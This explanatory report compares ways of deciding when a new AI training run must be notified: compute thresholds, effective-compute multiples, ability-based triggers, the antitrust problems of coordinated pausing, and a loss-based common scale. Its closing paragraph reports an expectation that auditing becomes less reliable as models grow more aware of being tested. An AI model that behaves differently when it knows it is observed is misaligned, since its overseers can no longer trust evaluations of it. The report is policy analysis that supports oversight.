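# When a new AI training run should be notified to others: competing definitions of "new enough"

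## What a notice about a training run is for

A training run is a computing job, or a linked set of jobs, that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model or changes an existing one. Some laws, treaty drafts and company proposals would have AI developers send a notice of certain runs to a regulator, a rival company, another government or the public. Developers start runs all the time, most of them small experiments, so every such scheme needs a rule, called a trigger, for which runs require a notice. Some triggers depend on how much computing a run uses. Others are based on how much more able the new model should be, on changes in its design or in what its training rewards, or on whether AI systems did the development work. A few put developers under a standing duty to report, whether or not a run involves anything new.

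### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It consists of a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a network. The architecture is that arrangement, including the path information takes through the network. Training exposes the network to data and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the outputs score better on some measure. The training objective is what this process rewards or penalises.

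Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next piece of text, or of other data, across an enormous collection. Its loss measures how badly it predicts data it has not seen. For text, this is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a one in eight chance would have a loss of ln 8, about 2.1. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, and here it would be 8. Post-training is all later training of the same model. Developers tune it on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs or actions that score well, such as code that passes its tests.

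Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that computers perform to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, so ten thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10²⁶. As training compute increases, loss falls along fairly regular curves, called "scaling laws", and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. This regularity is the main reason people can say anything useful about a model before it exists.

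The curves describe pretraining, however, and a forecast based on pretraining compute alone now leaves out more than it did. In 2024 Heim and Koessler treated fine-tuning, a part of post-training, as a small addition, usually around 1% of pretraining compute, though they estimated that post-training improvements could help as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Two years later heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific assessment, described post-training as an increasingly important source of progress.

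### Notice and approval

A developer giving notice tells the recipient what it is about to do, or has done, and carries on without needing permission. The recipient can prepare, ask questions or just file the notice. Under an approval rule, the developer cannot start the run or release the model until someone with authority agrees.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, raised both ideas in a February 2023 post. It suggested that at some point it might be "important to get independent review before starting to train future systems", which is at least partly a form of approval. It also said it was important that "major world governments have insight about training runs above a certain scale", which requires only notice. Some in the industry have since backed approval. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered a proposal by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company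 Anthropic, that would give the state power to stop a model.

In practice, notification is hard to separate from other duties, because legislators often attach them to the same trigger. As Heim and Koessler describe them, the 2023 US executive order and the EU's AI Act both attached security and testing obligations to the models a developer had to report. Filing the notice takes little effort, but the obligations that follow may be burdensome, which gives developers more reason to avoid the trigger.

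### Who receives a notice, and what is in it

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "before and during training" and to be open about how they did so, within limits of security and commercial secrecy. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, worked out what that might mean in practice. The proposed notice would give:

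- the expected start and end dates of the run, and the expected compute in FLOP;
- a description of the pretraining data, for instance how much biological sequence data it contains and what the company has done against data poisoning;
- the expected ability of the model, with a view on whether it will come near any of the company's own risk thresholds;
- the plan for monitoring progress, ability and risk while training is under way;
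- the location, ownership, energy source and capacity of the computing cluster, and the security around it;
- the teams inside and outside the company that will test the model, with their resources and the number of weeks they will have.

The first three lines are most useful together. Under scaling laws, the length of the run, the compute, the amount of data and the expected ability should be in some proportion to one another, so a company that reported enormous compute and a very modest model would invite questions. This is an easy first check on honesty, but it is only as reliable as the scaling laws behind it, and a developer that expects most of its gains from post-training could report a mismatch in good faith.

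Belfield expects little extra burden, since companies already hold all this information. That is convincing for dates, chips and buildings, but expected ability is a forecast, and Belfield concedes that surprises happen during training, which is the reason for the monitoring plan. Commercial secrecy is the harder objection, because dates and compute would give competitors insight into release plans and costs. Security is another, because details of a cluster's defences are useful to an attacker. To address both, Belfield proposes publishing a less detailed version and sending the full one to the home government.

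The use of a notice depends on who receives it. A home government can have testers available when the run ends, help protect the cluster from spies, and warn the police, schools or employment services that may have to deal with the result. It also gets some assurance that no secret frontier run is happening in its territory. The public can compare what a company promised before the run with what it did afterwards. A rival developer can hold back similar work, or reassure itself that nobody is racing ahead while it is being careful. Another state could similarly use a notice to avoid misreading a competitor's plans. The closest existing arrangement is probably the incident hotline between the United States and China, which Amodei (2026) mentions in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though it is for reporting incidents rather than announcing runs.

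A notice sent before a run gives everyone time to prepare, but it can only estimate what the model will be able to do. A notice sent after the run can include test results, but by then the company may already be using the model internally, or someone may have stolen a copy. A notice sent during the run can report surprises before training ends, provided the developer is looking for them.

### From a 2023 post to the slowdown debate

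The OpenAI post gave no figure for "a certain scale". The Decoder's *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training* attributes the post to Sam Altman, the company's head. Soon afterwards, the US order set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and the EU set one of 10²⁵. The purpose at that stage was to make training runs visible to governments. Belfield recalls that states used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog.

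By the summer of 2026, the debate had moved on to whether developers should slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a petition by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies for an international framework able to slow development. The signatories accepted that competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed coordination first among companies in democracies and then between states. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

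A company that slows down on condition that others do the same needs to be notified when the others begin a run. Notices that only inform a company's own government do not meet this need. Definitions of novelty have also started to matter. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving future models, which means someone has to decide which models qualify.

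### When rivals notify each other

Competition law is an obstacle to the most direct kind of notice, from one developer to another. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett (September 2023), describes the scheme that lawyers use as an example. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and holds back similar models. The other developers are notified and hold back similar models of their own. An investigation follows, and work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold. Developers can be notified by direct message, by public announcement, or through a third party such as an auditor that tests several companies' models.

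Alaga and Schuett offer four versions of their pausing scheme: voluntary pauses under public pressure, a contract among the developers, separate contracts with a common auditor, and a legal duty. In the EU, Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act is similar, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) analyzes the scheme under it. American courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds outright, and the standard example is an agreement to limit output. A contract among AI companies to pause development looks much like that. Voluntary pausing raises little concern because each firm decides alone. The common auditor version falls between these two, since one firm's failed test still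 keeps another firm's product off the market. A legal duty would largely remove the problem, because firms that pause to comply with a law are not conspiring.

Good intentions may not help. Felstead points to a case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The features that would make a pause work, including a duty to notify, would also prove to a court that an agreement existed.

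The competition concern is probably weaker if the notice comes with no promise to pause, since a company that only announces its plans has not committed to limiting anything. But competition authorities sometimes treat release dates and cost structures as sensitive, and a rival could work out a fair amount about both from a start date and a FLOP count. Belfield's solution is to choose the recipient carefully. Giving the information to a government or to everyone should raise no competition concern, while passing it privately to a few competitors might. Alaga and Schuett also favour a go-between.

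A lawsuit from September 2026 somewhat complicates the "everyone" half of that answer. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the alleged coordination was largely public, through Amodei's September essay and the other leaders' replies the same day. The allegations are unproven, but the companies' lawyers will have read them. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, but Altman replied that the work could begin without one.

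Federal officials have shown little sympathy for the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests that the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether existing law already allows safety cooperation. Until that question is settled, a notice sent to a regulator under a legal duty carries much less antitrust risk than one sent to a competitor.

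### Two errors and four tests

A trigger can miss a run that mattered, or bring in so many trivial runs that nobody reads the notices. Heim and Koessler describe the same problem with compute thresholds, which cover too much if set low and too little if set high. Alaga and Schuett worry about "wolf cries", alarms over harmless models that teach people to ignore later, justified ones.

The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Suppose that missing an important run does harm *m* and a needless notice does harm *c*. If *p* is the chance that a run matters, sending the notice is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *m*). If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a needless notice, any chance above 1% is enough. This favours wide triggers for notices but not for pauses, where *c* is enormous, and Alaga and Schuett accordingly want a very high threshold for their pauses. *c* also rises with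 the number of notices. The tenth in a month takes an official an hour or so to handle, but by the thousandth, officials may overlook the notice that matters.

Four tests follow for any trigger:

1. It catches the runs that matter without catching too many others.
2. A developer can apply it before the run begins.
3. A developer cannot easily avoid it while building much the same model.
4. Somebody other than the developer can check that a notice is true and that none is missing.

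Heim and Koessler's list of the useful features of training compute includes features similar to all four. It adds that compute is cheap to measure and that it tracks cost, so the burden falls on developers who can afford it. They wrote the list to argue for using compute, so compute is likely to do well on it.

The first two tests conflict. Heim and Koessler accept that estimates of risk and tests of a model's abilities come closer to what a regulator cares about, but these are hard to obtain early, when a first filter has to work. The same conflict appears in the definition of a frontier model that Alaga and Schuett borrow from Toby Shevlane and colleagues. Such a model is highly capable and differs from other models in its scale, its design, or its resulting mix of capabilities and behaviours. A developer can calculate the scale in advance and more or less knows the design when the run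 starts. The mix of capabilities probably matters most, but nobody can observe it until there is a model to test.

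## Notify when a run uses more than a set amount of computing

Most notification schemes require notice once training compute passes a set number of FLOP. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵. The United States had one at 10²⁶ until January 2025, and draft treaties contain thresholds as low as 10²². Heim and Koessler mention that an early draft of a Chinese AI law also lists training compute among its criteria for "critical AI".

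### The case for counting operations

Compute is only a stand-in for a model's abilities, which are what a regulator wants to know about. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains why governments accept the substitute. By the time anyone can test a model for dangerous abilities, it may have done harm, or someone may have stolen it. The compute figure is available before training starts, because a developer has to plan its chips and data first.

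Heim and Koessler make the fuller case, which starts from scaling laws: models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. They add that a more capable model will probably have more users, who rely on it more heavily, so its failures do more damage even if nobody misuses it. A company that rents out chips can also confirm the amount of compute without seeing the developer's data or methods. A developer who uses less compute to stay below the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted.

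The last argument for a compute threshold is that the burden of notification would be small. Belfield expects only a few companies to be capable of frontier runs, and each of them to do one or two a year. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Another jump of that size by 2030 would need tens of millions of top-end chips and five gigawatts of power, about what a city of a million people uses. A company that can pay for such a run can also afford to send a notice. Belfield acknowledges that the case for rules based on compute would be much weaker if scaling laws failed, algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

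### Doing the sum

A developer can estimate the compute for pretraining from two numbers it must choose anyway:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments, or other small units of data, that the model learns from. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes roughly 4 more FLOP per parameter for each token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and the formula then counts only those active parameters.

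Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³), or 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run would pass the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a tenth of the way through. It would finish just short of 10²⁶ FLOP, which it would pass with another 1.7 trillion tokens.

The same total can also be calculated from the hardware. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training, and large jobs might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 30,000 H100s would need about 93 days for the run. If a developer declared that many chips for six months and a total of 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, somebody should ask what the chips were used for during the remaining three months.

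Developers still have to agree on which computing to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that scaling laws describe pretraining, so there is no empirical basis for a threshold on pretraining and fine-tuning combined. Fine-tuning also used little compute when they wrote. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest case they knew of took about 14% of pretraining compute. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep updating the total.

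For the model in the example, this choice determines whether the total exceeds a 10²⁶ threshold. Adding the usual 1% for post-training gives 9.7 × 10²⁵, while adding 14% gives 1.09 × 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler are not very concerned about such borderline cases. The compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, so even a method that doubled every total would make models reach the threshold only about six months earlier. That is a good answer for a regulator watching a trend, but it is less reassuring to a rival that has agreed to hold back until it receives a notice.

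### The European rule

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three regimes, of which only the EU's AI Act is in force as law. The American order is no longer in effect, and Britain's code is still being developed and has no statutory backing.

The Act's duties start with general-purpose models. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance site, gives the working test for these as more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute plus the ability to generate language. Their providers have documentation and copyright duties, but the duty to notify starts at a higher threshold. Under Article 51 (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu), the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The model then counts as having systemic risk, which the European Commission's 2025 guidelines (copy hosted by PPC Land, 2025) describe as risk that is specific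 to the most advanced models and can significantly affect the EU market. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk.

Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, "cumulative" computing includes work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is training material that another model has written. Generating it takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, so producing five trillion tokens with a model that has 400 billion active parameters uses about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or two-fifths of the EU threshold, before the new model starts training. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, the Act also lets the Commission set calculation methods so that providers' figures are comparable and verifiable.

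The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission. According to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*, the two weeks start when the provider reaches the threshold or can reasonably foresee reaching it. The second condition matters more, because a provider planning a run of 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP can foresee that it will pass 10²⁵. Notice of a large run should therefore be due around the time the provider settles the plan, possibly before training begins. Ansari describes the existing regimes as placing duties on developers when the run is complete, which fits the testing duties better than the duty to notify.

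A provider can contest the presumption, but it must still send the notice. Article 52 allows it to attach arguments that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. A provider might succeed if its model is very large but has a narrow range of skills.

Modified models need a separate rule because most companies that adapt a model did not train it. Under the guidelines, a company that substantially changes another provider's model becomes the provider of a new model. The main indicator is how much compute the change took relative to the original training, so light fine-tuning does not make a company the provider of a new model.

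The Act may not cover models that never reach the market, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before release. Read literally, this would let a company train a very large model, use it only for its own research and notify no one. Ansari cites legal work that finds the exceptions for internal use to be narrow, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail how the duties apply to such use. For anyone who mainly fears secret frontier runs, this gap is probably more serious than the exact compute threshold.

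The computing threshold did not change in 2026, but on 2 August the Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), adopted less than two weeks before enforcement began, sets the procedure for such cases. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July, delayed other parts of the Act but left the duties for the largest models on schedule, according to the National Law Review.

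Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold as technology develops. A review was on its agenda in February, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Ansari's table still listed 10²⁵ in September.

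Counts of the models above the threshold differ widely. Tech Jacks Solutions relayed two counts from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. It reported 12 notable models in April 2026, and a month later its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported more than 30. One month of releases can hardly explain the difference, so the two counts probably include different kinds of model. The higher count fits better with Bertuzzi's report that tens of models would soon pass the threshold.

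### The American duty and its end

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Compute growing fourfold a year increases tenfold in about twenty months, so the two governments disagreed less than it might appear. The order covered "ongoing or planned" development of models above the threshold, so developers had to give notice in advance. Belfield expected the threshold to rise over time so that it would keep covering only a small number of systems.

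Two further triggers covered cases the main one missed. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report them, whatever they were used for. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth of the general one. It was lower because these models are much smaller than chatbots, yet officials feared they could help someone design a pathogen.

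The Commerce Department proposed a detailed version in September 2024. Companies would have reported every quarter on any run above 10²⁶ operations that was under way or planned to start within six months, then answered the department's questions. Six months is far more warning than the EU's rule seems likely to give, at least for a company that plans late. But plans change, so even an honest report could be out of date within months, which is presumably why the department wanted quarterly updates.

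President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the proposed rule was final, so it was never tested in practice.

### The lines in draft treaties

Some proposals for international agreements go much further than requiring notice. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which specify thresholds. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "pause button" for AI that would rely on control of computing. Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Other proposals include *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

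| Draft | Ban on training above | Oversight above | Post-training | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | ban above 10²³ FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100 chips |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | licence for changes that raise ability | ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁷ |
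| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | no figure | ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁸ |

The bans' compute thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. The model from the worked example, at 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a repeat of GPT-4 would both need a licence under Miotti or Aguirre and would both be illegal under the other two drafts.

A cluster running at Aguirre's speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would take about four months to reach the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, a normal length for a large run. At Miotti's limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, it would take more than three years, so the hardware limit in Miotti's draft would usually stop a developer long before the limit on total compute did. Sixteen H100s, the trigger in Scher's draft, can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week.

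Scher's draft is also the only one with a numerical threshold for post-training, set at a tenth of the threshold for its general ban. Under a cumulative total, once a base model is above the threshold, every later version is too, however trivial the change. A regulator must then either take a notice for each version or decide that the first notice covers them all, in which case a major improvement can go unreported. Counting post-training separately picks out the large changes. Miotti and colleagues set no number and instead require a licence for modifications that increase ability, so somebody must judge whether a modification does.

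A treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues for halting the race to superintelligence, uses the same figures as Scher's draft. A state would report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new international agency before it starts. The report would contain all the training code and an estimate of the total compute, and the agency's staff would have supervised access to the data. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead. But the agency could extend that period repeatedly, refuse the run if it had too little access to the data, ask for copies of the model during training, and order a pause if monitoring turned up worrying behaviour. The treaty text calls this reporting, but in effect the run needs the agency's approval, which is granted by default. Developers would have no obligations to the agency for runs below 10²² FLOP.

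### What better algorithms do to the line

The main objection to any fixed threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If efficiency triples each year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train can be matched with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. An American-style threshold would miss these later models from the start, and the EU's would begin to miss them about two years and five weeks after the original.

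Tripling is close to a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI researchers, who found that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their range was five to fourteen months. The compute needed to match a 10²⁶ model would fall below the EU line in almost four years at the slow end and in less than a year and a half at the fast end. Those figures predate much of the recent progress in post-training, so the current rate could well be higher.

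Heim and Koessler reply that this is gradual progress across the field, not a trick for avoiding the rule, and that regulators can change the number. They are right about the first point, but the EU's experience is discouraging on the second. Its threshold dates from 2023, although the Commission has had a legal duty to update it and many people have asked it to.

It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Koopmanschap and Barten say thresholds must fall to keep covering dangerous abilities, while Belfield wanted them to rise. Heim and Koessler see reasons for both. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while evidence that models of a given size are harmless is a reason to raise it, as is the growing number of smaller companies that can reach it. The disagreement is about what the threshold is for. If the largest runs today use 10²⁶ FLOP, a regulator who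 wants to cover every model as capable as today's best will need a threshold of about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. A regulator who wants to cover only the leading runs at that time will need one near 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 144 times higher, if those runs keep growing fourfold a year.

If notification is meant to warn others of something new, the threshold should rise over time. Leading developers use better algorithms as well as more chips, so the largest runs should still produce most new capabilities, and a smaller run that reproduces a two-year-old model isn't new. A scheme meant to track everyone who could build a dangerous model should use a falling threshold, because it has to catch those smaller runs too. But a falling threshold is harder to enforce, because smaller runs fit in smaller facilities, which inspectors have more trouble finding from a distance.

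Leaving the threshold unchanged also has drawbacks. More than 30 models exceed the EU threshold, so it is turning into a register of large models, and each year a notice is weaker evidence that anything unusual is happening. The claim that a compute threshold spares small developers also weakens over time. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a draft bill, written by Anthropic, that defined frontier models by the 10²⁵ line. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". That is an exaggeration for now, but cheaper chips are moving more developers toward the line. The drafters could address his objection by putting a schedule of threshold increases in the bill.

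### Ability that comes after pretraining

Post-training causes two problems, one of counting and one of meaning. The counting problem arises in reinforcement learning, where the model writes many attempts, a grader scores them, and the developer may train on only some. The formula with the 6 in it covers the tokens used for training but omits the discarded attempts, which also used compute. A developer who applied it in good faith would therefore report too little. Counting all the chip time fixes this. Even if reinforcement learning came to use as much compute as pretraining, the total would only double, which is again about six months of growth.

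The reported total can understate a model's performance, because post-training can improve a model substantially with little extra computing. Heim and Koessler put the gains from post-training at up to a factor of 20, so a model pretrained with 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like an unimproved one pretrained with 2 × 10²⁶. The extra work might add a few per cent to the total. Heim and Koessler would still leave post-training out of the count. One could instead conclude that the total omits what matters most, and that a lower, separate threshold like the one in Scher's draft would be a better fix. But Scher's factor of ten is a rough allowance, and nobody has shown that it is the right one.

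A training total also does not account for what happens after training. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it uses more computing to answer, either by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and picking the best. Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that uses these methods. Software that gives a model tools and memory can also turn a modest model into a capable agent, and developers can compress large models until they run on consumer hardware. Ansari finds that none of the three regimes in his comparison addresses any of this. That is slightly too strong for the EU, since Recital 111 counts the compute a model uses to write training data, though not the compute it uses to answer customers.

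The 10²⁴ figure only illustrates the mechanism and is not a measurement, and extra computing helps much more on problems with checkable answers than on others. Long reasoning is also expensive to offer to millions of people, because a developer pays for it every time someone asks a question but pays for training only once. A company can much more easily afford it for a few internal tasks, such as research on its next model, and outsiders are least likely to see those uses.

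Some ways around a threshold need no new science. Ansari cites work by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos that lists four, including reusing parts of existing models. Defences against them depend on more than where the threshold is set.

### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, draws the strongest conclusion from these objections. According to Ansari's summary, she holds that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not reliably mean more danger. Heim and Koessler concede that some large models are of little concern and some small ones could be dangerous, but they argue that she faults thresholds for failing at something they should not be used for. In their view, a compute threshold should only identify the models that deserve a closer look, and tests of a model's abilities should then determine what protections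 it needs. Where a rule imposes precautions based on compute alone, they think the regulator should be able to lift them later.

This defence is persuasive for notices in particular, because a needless notice does little harm. Misses are harder to excuse, because a model that the first filter misses never gets a closer look. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as update the number. Ansari likewise keeps training compute as an early screen but argues for separate oversight of how companies run their models.

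Wherever the threshold is set, though, it measures a run's size rather than its novelty. A company would have to give notice if it repeated last year's run at the same scale, but not if it tried an untested design at a hundredth of that scale. Scaling laws justify treating size as a sign of novelty only while developers get new abilities mainly by making models bigger.

Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with other measures as scaling laws become less reliable. Ability tests would help identify the most capable models, and user numbers would help identify the most widely used ones, but neither is available before a run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier without a fixed number, including any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. That definition stays current as the field advances without being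 amended, but a developer deciding whether to send a notice before a run would have to predict how the model will perform.

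## Notify when a run is expected to bring a jump in ability

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some of them advanced the frontier. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports this disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish and adds that outsiders had assumed the runs were much larger. Under the old American threshold, Anthropic would not have had to notify anyone about those models.

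Cases like these support a trigger based on ability. Governments and rival developers want warning of what a model will be able to do, whatever its training compute. An ability trigger also covers improvement from any source, so legislators don't have to amend it when developers find a new way to make models better. But the developer has to forecast the model's ability before the run, or forecast something that tends to correlate with it.

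### More powerful than the current frontier

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and information sharing. The commitments about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text listed the frontier models at the time, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2.

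This kind of comparison contains no number that can go out of date, but it leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. The word "overall" leaves unclear how to treat a model that is much better at biology and slightly worse at everything else. The named list made the test easier to apply, but within months it no longer reflected the frontier. A company also cannot compare its plans with models its rivals have not released. According to Faisal, the lowest loss on Anthropic's published curve belongs to a system that the company uses only internally.

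Comparing each run with the best existing model also exempts companies that are catching up. Suppose the best model in the world scores 150 on some scale of ability. A company whose last model scored 130 could train one that scores 149 without notifying anyone, while the leader would have to give notice of a run that takes it from 150 to 151. A rival deciding whether to hold back might accept that, since only the leader's run raises the highest score. But a government that wants to know who could build a dangerous model would get no notice from the company that had just caught up.

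### Multiples of effective compute

The early safety frameworks of two companies used effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that uses it counts as 3 × 10²⁶. Developers can estimate the adjustment by training small models with the old and new methods and comparing the compute each needs to reach the same loss.

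Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, called for tests of dangerous abilities whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a run. Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Both also set a three-month interval for testing, to catch gains from post-training. These rules covered the companies' own testing and did not provide for notifying outsiders, but they addressed the same problem of deciding when a model differs enough from the last one to need new tests.

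If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency triples, the effective compute of the largest runs grows twelvefold a year. At that rate, it takes a little under seven months to grow fourfold and just under nine to grow sixfold. A leading company would send one or two notices a year under either rule, about as many as the frontier runs Belfield expected each company to do.

A multiple does not go out of date the way a fixed threshold does, and it could have covered Anthropic's runs below 10²⁶ FLOP if better methods made up the difference. Its main weakness is that only the developer can calculate it, because outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has and how long they ran, but not how efficient its unpublished methods are. The efficiency adjustment is also less exact than it looks, because a method that triples efficiency in small models may do less in large ones, or may help with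 code but hardly at all with biology.

Both companies later loosened the rule. Anthropic's October 2024 version counted the fourfold increase in the areas that matter for risk and also required a new assessment after six months' worth of post-training improvements. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision dropped the multiple and called for regular tests of the strongest models, with extra tests for any model that might show an exceptional increase in ability. This revision is close to the White House wording, with the company's own earlier models as the baseline.

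Developers derive the adjustment from loss, so effective compute is largely loss expressed in other units. They could report the loss itself instead.

### Pachocki's common scale

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that others be notified when a training run is expected to bring a jump in ability. He argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly draw on an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a program that gives the next token probability *p* can store it in −log₂ *p* bits, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. If surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, a single measure of compression should track them all, "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process".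 Davidmanheim (2026) quotes that passage at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

OpenAI has privately tracked this loss since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The essay published it for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, all measured on OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of the training data. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Compressing that code would take an average of about 1.43 bits per token with GPT-3.5 and about 1.10 with a model at 0.76.

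Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between roughly 0.70 and 0.68, or about one bit per token. He writes that he does not know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects the main methods for auditing models to become less reliable as models become more aware of being tested.

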